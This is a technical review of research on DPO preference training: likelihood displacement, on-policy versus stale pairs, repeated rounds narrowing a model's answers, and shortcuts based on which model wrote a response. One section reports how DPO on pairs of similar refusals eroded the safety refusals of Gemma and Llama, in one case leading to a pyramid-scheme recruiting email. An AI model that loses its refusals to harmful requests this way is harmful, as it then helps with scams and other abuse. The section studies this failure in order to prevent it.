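The room $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, averaged over fresh samples at temperature 1, equals the policy's entropy, a standard measure of how varied its answers are. The model's own outputs therefore run out of room only when its answers hardly vary, which repeated rounds of training can cause.

What own outputs do lack is gradient. The push on a chosen token's logit has size $1-p$, which is 0.30 for a typical token in Baichuan2's own answers and 0.76 for one in the dataset solutions. Pushes can also cancel. If the chosen responses are random samples from the current policy, independent of the rejected ones, their pushes average zero at the first step, just as those of SPIN's rejected responses do. When the rejected responses come from another model, the average gradient at that step is

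$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big]=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

which is SFT on the rejected responses with the sign reversed. This gives the second premise a better foundation than a shortage of room does.

### Which response moves

The second premise fits the Baichuan2-33B results. When the model's own best answers were chosen over Qwen's, almost all of the margin came from a drop in the likelihood of the rejected answers. But training on pairs in which the model wrote both answers gave the best mathematics scores, even though the likelihood of both answers fell slightly, so a margin that comes from lowering the rejected answer's likelihood isn't necessarily harmful.

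Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that one training step raises a response's probability if the response wins more of its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards predict. At the start of training, the predicted share is exactly half, so even an already likely response becomes more likely if it wins most of its comparisons. The increase depends on the response's squared gradient, so it may be small.

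The theorem leaves out how training on one response affects the likelihood of others, which the researchers' own experiment shows to be important. One training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but it also raised the likelihood of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one. One step on a whole batch made many of the chosen responses less likely. The researchers attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses, which can occur whoever wrote them.

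### What the loss leaves open

The third premise is correct, as Fisch and colleagues' result already implied. Kim and colleagues explain that it holds because multiplying the probabilities of all the training responses to a prompt by the same factor leaves every margin unchanged. A policy that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.006 and the rejected one 0.001, and puts the other 0.993 on gibberish, has the same loss as one that gives them 0.6 and 0.1.

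This is true whoever wrote the chosen response, so it is not an objection to the model's own outputs in particular. Fresh outputs from the model reduce the problem. The policy is unconstrained only on text that the data never contain. If it moved much of its probability to bad text, it would soon produce that text as a sample, which a judge could then reject. A fixed dataset with two answers per prompt does not allow this correction.

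### Three sources of own chosen responses

A developer can pick the best of several samples, have the model answer with a hint and then remove the hint, or reuse answers from an earlier round. These methods differ in whether the chosen response is on-policy and in what the model learns from it. The table includes a random sample for comparison.

| Chosen response | On-policy when training starts? | Average first push from the chosen side |
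|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the current model | Yes | None |
| Best of several samples from the current model | Yes | Towards what the judge prefers |
| Answer written with a hint, trained on without it | No | Towards the model's behaviour with the hint |
| Answer saved from an earlier round | No, if the model has trained since | Back towards the earlier model's answers |

Selecting the best sample changes the distribution only slightly. Choosing the best of $n$ samples makes any given response at most $n$ times as likely as it is in a single sample, so with eight samples, the log-probability of the whole response rises by at most 2.1 nats. Even these pairs become off-policy once training has changed the model, unless the developer samples again.

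Kim and colleagues used this recipe for two rounds on Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT. They replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the model's own best samples, as scored by a reward model. The second round used new samples from the first-round model, so the chosen responses were on-policy at the start of each round. The first-round model beat a model trained on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons, and the second-round model beat the first-round model in 52.1%. The second-round model beat the original-data model in 58.6%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the other two win rates would imply only 55%, so these figures are probably imprecise. Rewards rose in both rounds, including on unfamiliar prompts.

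### Answers written with a hint

G-Zero is a clear case of chosen responses that are off-policy from the first step. A second model, the Proposer, writes the questions and hints, and reinforcement learning rewards it for hints that change the first model's behaviour. For a question $q$, a hint $h$ and an unassisted answer $a$ of $T$ tokens, Huang and colleagues measure the change as

$$\delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\big]$$

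The Proposer learns to make $\delta$ large, but the data filter then keeps the half of the pairs with the smallest $\delta$. Without the division by $T$, the average of $\delta$ over unassisted answers would be the KL divergence from the model without the hint to the model with it. The probability of a hinted answer without its hint depends on the divergence in the opposite direction.

In the filtered data for Qwen3-8B-Base, $\delta$ averaged between 0.04 and 0.06 for every type of question. If the opposite divergence is similar, removing the hint makes a typical token of the hinted answer only about 5% less likely. Baichuan2-33B's own answers and the dataset solutions differed by 1.07 points per token, roughly twenty times as much. So the hinted answers that pass the filter, though off-policy by definition, are probably close to what the model would write without the hint.

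The limited-room argument is also wrong about the start of training in this case. The rejected answers are the model's own unassisted samples, so their gradients roughly cancel one another, leaving approximately SFT on the hinted answers. The cancellation is inexact because of G-Zero's filter, its sampling temperature, and its loss, which divides each log-probability by the response's length.

Two rounds produced modest gains. The average in the table covers seven scores, four of which measure instruction following. The AIME columns show scores on competition mathematics.

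| Model | Stage | AlpacaEval 2 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Before | 8.9 | 10.4 | 7.2 | 34.0 |
| | Round 1 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 35.0 |
| | Round 2 | 8.5 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Before | 24.1 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 42.8 |
| | Round 1 | 23.9 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 43.1 |
| | Round 2 | 27.9 | 6.8 | 0.6 | 43.9 |

Huang and colleagues introduced the filter partly to keep training stable, and they tested alternatives to it in the first round on Qwen:

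| Pairs kept, ranked by $\delta$ | AlpacaEval 2 | Instruction following | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.9 | 52.8 | 8.8 | 34.0 |
| Lower half | 9.1 | 53.0 | 11.8 | 35.0 |
| Middle 60% | 9.1 | 51.8 | 12.5 | 34.4 |
| Upper half | 9.7 | 52.0 | 10.4 | 34.0 |
| All | 9.1 | 53.1 | 10.6 | 34.7 |

Training on the upper half, presumably the most off-policy, brought almost no average gain, but it did not make the model collapse. It gave the best AlpacaEval score, and instruction following fell by less than a point. The hints in that half may also be worse for training, since Huang and colleagues suspect that more of them give the answer away, so likelihood and quality again vary together.

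### Calm replies from Gemma

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, used a similar method to change a model's tone. Gemma-3-27B-it tends to write apparently distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers. The researchers gave it impossible number puzzles with reassuring text added to the prompts, kept conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1 on a ten-point frustration scale, and then removed the reassuring text. Gemma's replies in these conversations became the chosen responses, so it had written them under different prompts from those used in training. The rejected responses were replies to the same puzzles that scored 3 or more for frustration. They came from samples collected during the evaluations, which implies that Gemma wrote them too.

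One pass over 280 such pairs (35 updates at $\beta=0.1$) reduced the share of replies scoring 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%. The effect carried over to factual questions and ordinary user requests, although the training data contained only puzzles. Scores on mathematics, science, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall. Two thirds of the rejected replies scored only 3, so training mostly on mild examples was enough to remove nearly all the extreme ones.

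The rejected replies appear to have been essential. SFT on 650 calm replies, mixed with 500 ordinary instruction examples, did not reduce frustration. It also nearly doubled the length of replies on one test, from 447 to 836 words, whereas DPO left the length almost unchanged at 433. The comparison is not exact because SFT ran for two epochs at twice the learning rate. Still, the result fits the gradient arithmetic. The researchers had selected the rejected replies for frustration, so the updates against them would not be expected to cancel.

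The second premise may therefore describe this experiment well, with much of the margin coming from the rejected replies, but the outcome was still good. However, when the researchers made the trained model continue replies that were already extremely frustrated, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. Soligo and colleagues conclude that DPO prevented such spirals without teaching the model to recover from them.

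### Human text over the model's own

SPIN does the reverse, using text from an SFT dataset, often written by people, as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The likelihood of the chosen text usually has more room to rise than that of the model's own output, and the dataset gives training a target. Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, the upward push on chosen text and the downward push on rejected text cancel on average, so the model stops learning.

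The model may not approach that target smoothly. In an iteration, the model $\pi_t$ is both the reference model and the author of the rejected responses. Putting this into the formula for the exact minimum of the DPO loss gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)^{1/\beta}\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-1/\beta}$$

Training to the exact minimum makes the new model match the data at $\beta=1$ but overshoot it at $\beta=0.1$. Suppose 60% of the dataset's answers to a prompt are formal, compared with 50% of the model's. At $\beta=0.1$, 98% of the trained model's answers would be formal. Nearly all rejected answers in the next iteration would then be formal, and the model would swing almost completely to informal ones. Real runs stop long before the minimum, so the length of each iteration matters as much as the source of the responses.

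### Fixed and refreshed pairs

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, compared DPO on fixed and refreshed pairs of a model's own responses, using a toy model whose responses are points on a plane. The true distribution has eight clusters of points. One reference model covers six of them, and a compressed version covers three or four. A perfect judge prefers whichever of two points is nearer to a target cluster. In the refreshed version of DPO, the current policy generates both responses in each new pair at every training step. In the fixed version, the initial reference model, from which the policy starts, generates all the pairs once.

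The experiment mainly tested whether to align a model before or after compressing it. Over 20 runs per setting, aligning first gave higher rewards with both refreshed and fixed pairs. It also gave much more consistent results than compressing first when the pairs were refreshed. With fixed pairs, the two orders were about equally consistent, partly because aligning first gave more variable results than before. Aligning first preserved more of the true distribution in every fixed-pair setting, but not in every refreshed-pair setting. Cha and Cho suggest that fixed pairs let the model move towards the target without forgetting other clusters. The model's outdated responses evidently did not ruin training, but the toy model lacks the overlap between responses that causes displacement in language models.

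### Why repeated rounds narrow a model's answers

Refreshing the data has its own risk, loss of diversity. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse repeated rounds of IPO, the loss that aims for a fixed margin. With $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of each round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\;\pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\;e^{w_t(i)/\beta}$$

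Here $w_t(i)$ is the average probability that response $i$ beats a response drawn from that round's sampling distribution, which can mix the latest policy with an older source. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference model follows the latest policy. The reference model stays the original one at $\alpha=0$ and becomes the latest policy at $\alpha=1$.

Two responses are enough to show the effect. Let judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, and let the model start by giving each half the time. A's average win rate is then always 0.1 higher than B's, so at $\beta=0.1$ each round adds 1 to the log-odds of A. The share of A develops as follows:

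| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ($\alpha=0$) | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Halfway mixture ($\alpha=0.5$) | 73% | 85% | 87% | 88% |
| Latest policy ($\alpha=1$) | 73% | 95% | 99.3% | 100% |

A mild preference turns into near certainty only if the reference model keeps changing. Chen and colleagues prove the general result for any number of responses, provided that the responses have a consistent ranking and preferences are stronger between responses further apart in it. At $\alpha=1$, all probability eventually goes to the top response. At lower values, the policy settles at a distribution that can still be very concentrated. Their claim that a more diverse original reference model cannot fundamentally prevent this concentration is right at $\alpha=1$, but at lower values the original model still affects the limit. In the two-response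 example, the limit includes the original model's log-odds in full.

Their main experiments apply the formula for 3,000 rounds to preferences derived from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings, with four responses per prompt. The experiments do not train a language model. Across 4,924 prompts with consistent rankings, diversity fell to almost nothing as $\alpha$ or the strength of the updates increased. On 118 prompts with circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the policy could instead oscillate indefinitely. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO can also oscillate in this way.

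DPO's concentration on the best response follows from the solution that Rafailov and colleagues derived. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data cover all responses, each ideal round multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. When every round starts from the latest policy, $T$ rounds multiply the original probabilities by $e^{Tr/\beta}$, the same as a single round with $\beta/T$. The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the pairs, so in this ideal case external pairs would narrow the model's answers just as much.

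Concentration is sometimes the goal. Kim and colleagues study online DPO in a toy model that predicts a number and earns more reward the closer its prediction is to the correct number. If the variance of its answers starts at 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the variance after $t$ ideal rounds is $0.1/(0.1+2t)$, which is about 0.05 after one round and 0.005 after ten. The average error shrinks in the same proportion, so the answers become less diverse because they are becoming more accurate. The same narrowing would be undesirable if the model were writing stories or giving advice.

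Cha and Cho saw this happen in small language models from the SmolLM2 family. In each of 2,000 iterations, they sampled 128 continuations of the single word "The" from the current policy and grouped them into 64 pairs. The chosen response in each pair was the one to which another small model assigned the higher probability. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. The average rewards of chosen and rejected responses both rose. The gap between them widened at first, then shrank sharply as the policy began to generate a few nearly identical sentences.

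That state is hard to leave. When the chosen and rejected responses are the same, their gradients cancel, so training on new pairs cannot restore variety. To avoid it, Cha and Cho kept the checkpoint at which the gap was widest. Their experiment used a single prompt and a judge that rewards likely text, which makes it unusually easy for the model to lose diversity. The result therefore shows that on-policy DPO can fail this way, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

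### How much direct evidence there is

None of these experiments shows that using a model's own off-policy outputs as chosen responses is enough to cause failure. G-Zero and the Gemma study come closest to testing this, and both report improvements. Their worst result came from the upper half of G-Zero's pairs, which lowered instruction following by less than a point. Neither study varies the likelihood of the chosen response while holding quality fixed, and benchmark scores can't show whether that likelihood fell. SmolLM2 lost diversity when trained on freshly sampled pairs, so that result isn't evidence against off-policy ones. The damage that *Unintentional Unalignment* found in refusal training came mostly from pairs of two refusals, so the similarity of the responses is a more likely cause than an off-policy chosen response.

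## The conditions under which training destroys existing alignment

A chat model that already refuses most harmful requests can stop doing so during DPO, even when every training prompt is harmful and the labels always rank refusals above harmful answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* demonstrated this with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Later work found that DPO can also fail when the reference model favours the rejected response or when training repeats the same pairs too often. These failures do not always make the model less safe.

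### Training two models to refuse

The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should decline. The researchers used 435 of them, about 370 for training and the rest for testing. Each model being trained answered every prompt twice at temperature 1, so both responses in each pair were on-policy at the first step. A judge model then classified each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals always ranked above non-refusals, and the ranking model PairRM chose between two responses of the same type.

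Because the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the prompts produced two refusals. Each model trained on its own pairs for one epoch with $\beta=0.1$, or about a dozen updates at 32 pairs per batch.

| | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before DPO | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| Refusal rate after DPO | 54.8% | 33.4% |
| Change in log-probability of chosen responses | −59.2 | −48.1 |

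These refusal rates are for the training prompts, and the test prompts showed similar drops. The researchers made no attempt to preserve helpfulness, so these drops did not come from the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety. One training prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama refused twice before training and wrote the email afterward. Training with IPO failed in the same way.

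### Why two refusals are a dangerous pair

Two refusals by the same model usually have much in common. For example, both of Llama's answers to the pyramid-scheme prompt declined in one sentence and then asked whether it could help with something else. The model's hidden states are similar in both texts, so an update that makes the rejected refusal less likely also tends to make the chosen one less likely. Both are samples of how the model normally declines, so the update can affect its other refusals too. The label gives no information about whether to refuse, because both responses refuse. In a mixed pair, the rejected response is a harmful answer, so the update lowers the likelihood of that answer instead of a refusal.

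The CHES score, which measures how similar two responses' hidden states are, fits this explanation. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than mixed pairs. The researchers also trained each model only on pairs of refusals, and separately only on pairs of non-refusals. In both cases the chosen responses became less likely, and refusal rates dropped as they had with the full dataset.

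Training on pairs of non-refusals did not produce more refusals. This is surprising because it made both harmful answers less likely, and the lost probability might have been expected to go to responses of the opposite kind. Training did favour one harmful answer over the other, which may have encouraged compliance in general. Similarity within pairs therefore helps to predict whether training will go wrong, but not which responses will become more likely.

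Another result is hard to explain with the gradient alone. The researchers got similar results when they broke ties at random instead of using PairRM, so a preference by PairRM for softer refusals cannot be the main cause. Random labels also make the chosen and rejected refusals interchangeable. Averaging the first-order change in the chosen log-probability over both possible labels gives

$$\frac{\eta w}{2}\Big[\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2-g_c\cdot g_r\big)+\big(\lVert g_r\rVert^2-g_c\cdot g_r\big)\Big]=\frac{\eta w}{2}\lVert g_c-g_r\rVert^2$$

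which cannot be negative. At the first step, then, a randomly labelled pair should on average make its own chosen response more likely, while its effects on other pairs average to zero. A large drop in refusals suggests that the updates were too large for this approximation. The researchers had tried five learning rates and picked the largest at which the loss still ended below its starting value.

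### Filtering the pairs or adding an SFT term

The researchers compared three remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, about 18 pairs. The second kept all the pairs but added an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response. They tried three strengths for this term and used the one that gave the highest refusal rate. The third replaced the model's own pairs with "gold" pairs from other models, in which human raters had labelled the chosen response a refusal and the rejected one a non-refusal.

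| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| All own pairs, with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Filtered own pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, to a higher level than with the SFT term |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering produced more refusals than the SFT term, even though the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability. The SFT term protected the chosen responses from this loss but kept the many pairs that teach nothing about refusing. Filtering removed most of those pairs, so the remaining ones mainly contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer.

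Filtering also shortened training, since 18 pairs do not fill a batch. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Fewer updates could explain why the refusal rate did not fall, though not why it rose. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would be a useful comparison. The gold pairs are weaker evidence because they differed from the original pairs in authorship and mix of response types, and the models trained on them at a fifth of the learning rate.

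*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) takes these results to suggest that similar pairs might contribute more to displacement than others. Some developers already require a score gap between the two responses. For the Japanese model family described in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge scored several of each model's own responses, and the developers paired the best with the worst. Safety pairs had to differ by at least one point on a five-point scale. This rule excludes pairs of refusals with the same score, but two similarly worded refusals could still be paired if their scores differed enough.

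### When DPO stops matching RLHF

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate a different problem in the reference model. Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The solution to the RLHF objective then satisfies

$$\delta^*=\delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their true rewards, which is positive if people prefer the chosen response. If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, $\delta^*$ is negative. RLHF's optimal policy then still prefers the rejected response, because the penalty for leaving the reference model outweighs the reward. Yang and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives only if this never happens, that is, if every pair satisfies

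$$\delta_{\text{ref}}>-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

For example, with $\beta=0.1$ and a reward difference of 1, RLHF would stop at a policy that ranks the pair wrongly if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 10 points of log-probability. DPO would instead keep widening the margin in favour of the chosen response without limit.

The proof assumes that each label is certain, and this assumption matters more than the sign of $\delta^*$. If many people label the same pair and their votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss reaches its minimum at the RLHF solution, even when $\delta^*$ is negative. If each pair has only one label, DPO has no finite minimum, even for pairs that satisfy the condition. The inequality is therefore most useful for identifying pairs on which RLHF would leave the model ranking the wrong response higher.

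In practice DPO can also stop too early on such pairs. Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that still prefer the rejected response, but less strongly than the reference model does. The loss falls as a policy moves into this space. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) had already shown that the DPO loss can fall substantially without correcting any rankings. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 47 points and $\beta=0.1$. The loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.009 before the ranking flips, and by then the pair's weight in the gradient has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.0009. *FocalPO* (2025) recommends concentrating training on pairs the model already ranks correctly, which is the opposite of the usual advice.

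Yang and colleagues tested the condition on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a public dataset that pairs the model's own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. At $\beta=0.1$, 45.5% of pairs violated it. The term $\Delta r/\beta$ averaged only 0.20, while $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the outcome depended almost entirely on which response had the higher probability under the reference model. One would expect a figure near half if an answer's likelihood had little to do with its quality. Length alone can change the log-probability by tens of points.

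The figure therefore does not mean that nearly half of the model's preferences were misaligned. DPO on this dataset raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.5% to 25.1%, even though many of its pairs broke the condition.

### A deliberately worsened reference model

Yang and colleagues tested the condition directly by making the reference model worse. They ran SFT on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then used the resulting model as both the reference model and the starting point for DPO on the remaining pairs. They compared DPO with their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which requires a larger margin for each pair.

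| Share of data used to worsen the model | Pairs that break the condition | Win rate after DPO | Win rate after CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The win rates are again length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, but GPT-4.1 replaced the earlier judge, so they cannot be compared with the 25.1% above. CPO also lost ground, since it scored 34.0% under the new judge when it started from the unaltered model. DPO's score did not fall steadily as the reference model got worse, and the larger shares also left fewer clean pairs for training. The training records are more direct evidence. During DPO, many pairs entered the region between the reference model's ranking and the correct one and stayed there, whereas most left it during CPO.

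These results suggest that DPO has trouble repairing a model that prefers bad answers. They do not show that DPO removes existing alignment, because the extra SFT caused the initial damage and the tests contained no harmful requests.

### Conditions for losing alignment

The table rates each proposed condition by how well it explains a loss of alignment. This is a stricter standard than whether the condition makes training less effective.

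| Condition | Did an experiment vary it? | Evidence that it causes loss of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The two responses are similar | Yes, by selecting pairs by type and by CHES score | Strong for two models, although filtering also shortened training |
| The chosen response gains little probability | No, researchers inferred it from theory and measurements | Weak, since refusals rose in a run where the chosen responses lost probability |
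| The reference model favours the rejected response | Yes, through SFT on rejected responses | Weak, since the tests covered only general quality |
| Training repeats fixed pairs many times | Yes, with one, two and four epochs | Moderate for loss of general quality, none for safety |
| The pairs are stale | Partly, by substituting another model's responses | Weak, since the gains shrank but the model did not forget |
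| No term holds up the chosen response | Yes, by adding an SFT term | Strong that the term can protect refusals, but its absence is not enough to cause harm |

The theory behind the second condition comes from Kim and colleagues. None of these experiments varied only how much the chosen response gained. Soligo and colleagues' success with Gemma suggests that training on a chosen response the model can already produce is not enough to cause harm.

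Ordinary DPO has no term that keeps the chosen response likely, yet it usually improves models, so the missing term allows the damage but does not cause it. Cho and colleagues found that adding a likelihood term stops the rejected response from dominating the loss. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show how little ordinary DPO protects the chosen response by proving that its loss also follows from a flawed version of RLHF, whose penalty for leaving the reference model covers only responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset earns at least as much reward, every optimal policy for that version cuts all the training responses, including the chosen ones, to at most 37% of their original probability.

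Training can also fail in two other ways that the table does not cover. One is when the preference data rewards something other than refusing. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Refusal rates on harmful prompts fell by 9.1 points between SFT and DPO, or by 6.8 points if the last part of pretraining had included safety data. People using a chatbot may prefer answers that comply, which would explain these drops without any displacement between similar refusals. Llama's drop of 41 points in the refusal experiment was far larger.

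The other condition is an uneven mix of comparisons. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so the second is the best. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. Of 60 comparisons, 50 were between the first and third responses. DPO raised $\theta$ to favour the first over the third, which cut the best response's probability from 0.33 to 0.21 and the average reward from 1 to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each kind, the best response's probability rose to 0.48 and the average reward to 1.17. Real models have far more parameters, but the example shows how frequent comparisons can lower the probability of a good response that they do not include.

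### Many passes and stale pairs

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with preferred and dispreferred summaries, using $\beta=0.01$. These were fixed pairs from an existing dataset, not samples from the model being trained. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those of the original model:

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate against the original model |
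|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% |
| 4 | 34.7% |

After four epochs, the model was clearly worse at the task than before training. Many chosen summaries had already lost probability in the first epoch, before the win rate fell. Of those, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three epochs. A modified loss that resists this displacement kept the win rate between 50.6% and 51.0% throughout, which suggests that repeated epochs harm the model partly by lowering these probabilities. The researchers tested other models and datasets for displacement, but measured win rates for only one model and task.

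*StalePO* (2026) calls preference data stale if, in many pairs, the current model's output beats the chosen response on most dimensions of quality and loses on only a few. In machine translation, this happens when people correct an older system's output and developers later use the corrected translations as chosen responses to train a better system. Raising the probability of these responses can teach the new model the old one's weaknesses along with the corrections. This could plausibly reduce quality, but the definition does not establish how often it happens.

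*CroCo* (2026) gives some evidence that off-policy pairs make DPO less useful without destroying what the model could already do. It ran the same DPO pipeline on EuroLLM-9B twice, once with the model's own responses and once with responses by aya-3B. Pairs of the model's own responses beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. Pairs from aya-3B gained at most 1.7 points and often left scores flat or slightly lower, but they caused no catastrophic forgetting.

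### The effect of beta and the learning rate

In theory, a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model, but it also shrinks the gradient, so updates are smaller at a fixed learning rate. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the combined effect by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, with plain gradient descent. The KL divergence from the reference model was 0.54 per token at $\beta=0.01$ and 0.83 at $\beta=0.002$. At still smaller values of $\beta$, the divergence fell until the model hardly changed.

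Kruzhilov explains this with a simple stopping rule. Suppose training on a pair effectively ends when its weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ drops to some tolerance $\tau$. The margin reached by then is

$$m=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

If $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the initial weight is already below the tolerance and training never starts. The margin is largest at about $\beta=4.6\,\tau$, which was near 0.003 in these runs. That is far below the common setting of 0.1, so a smaller $\beta$ still allowed more movement over most of the usual range. Adam-type optimisers, which are common, partly hide the effect because they rescale the gradient.

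The loss may not show how far a model has moved, so a developer who watches only the loss could miss a large change in behaviour. Two UltraFeedback runs, one with $\beta=0.01$ and the other with $\beta=0.02$ and half the learning rate, had almost identical validation losses. But their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates differed by about 14 points. On HelpSteer3, the KL divergences differed tenfold in the same kind of comparison.

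None of these experiments tested refusals. In the refusal training, *Unintentional Unalignment* kept $\beta$ at 0.1 for every DPO run and used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ on the models' own pairs. That is ten times the highest rate in the paper's one-token and CHES experiments, where changing the rate made little difference. A lower rate might have prevented much of the drop in refusals, but finding out would require measuring refusals across a range of rates.

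### When the probabilities fall and the model improves

The probability of one chosen response can fall while the total probability of good answers rises. In the refusal experiment, filtering made both models refuse more often even though the chosen responses lost 28 to 46 points of log-probability. Training Baichuan2-33B on its own mathematics answers was a milder case. In the summarisation experiment, one epoch of DPO lowered the probability of many chosen summaries without making the model's own summaries worse.

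*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) suggests that some displacement may be part of learning. Chosen responses are often near the peaks of the reference model's distribution. If the preferences require a wide range of styles or a balance between several goals, the improved policy may need to spread its probability more evenly, which lowers the probability of those responses. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for complex tasks such as general instruction following. It predicts a flatter distribution after training, whereas Ren and Sutherland measured a sharper one when they trained small models on responses the models had not generated themselves. Measuring the entropy of a model's answers alongside their quality would help distinguish this harmless spreading from the squeezing effect.

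## How the source of a response becomes a shortcut

DPO can also fail when it correctly shifts probability toward the chosen responses and away from the rejected ones. The loss falls whenever the model separates the two, and the model can use any feature that distinguishes them. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label but isn't the quality the developer wants to teach. In fixed-source pairs, one generator writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. Authorship therefore predicts the label perfectly, and DPO can reinforce any habit that distinguishes the first generator from the second, whether or not that habit makes a response better.

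There is good evidence that text reveals its author and that DPO can learn differences between authors. The evidence that this makes models worse is more mixed, and some developers deliberately train on fixed-source pairs.

### How well text reveals its author

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model had written a response. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and fine-tuned a text-embedding model on 10,000 responses from each. The classifier correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier for four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters reached 96.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

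To find out what gives the author away, they altered the responses and trained new classifiers on the results:

| What the classifier read | Accuracy, five chat models | Accuracy, four open models |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% | 77.7% |
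| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify which model wrote a response, and paraphrasing the response does little to hide its source. The classifiers named the right model about half the time from the first token alone. Their accuracy stayed above 91% when the open models were asked to write at most 100 words or to use plain text without formatting.

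Developers usually build fixed-source pairs from two sizes of one model family, whose responses are harder to tell apart. Classifiers trained to distinguish two sizes of Qwen2.5 had accuracies from 63.1% (14B and 32B) to 85.5% (14B and 72B), against 50% for guessing. But these classifiers read one response at a time, and the source is easier to identify when comparing two responses to the same prompt, as DPO does. If the classifier's scores for each model follow bell curves of equal width, the 77.0% accuracy for the 7B and 14B models would rise to about 85% on pairs.

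Results for a single model suggest that same-source pairs carry little of this signal. When Sun and colleagues sampled one Llama model with different decoding methods, classifiers could tell any two methods apart with at most 59.6% accuracy. But a model's outputs from an earlier stage of training can look like another author's. Classifiers separated the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy.

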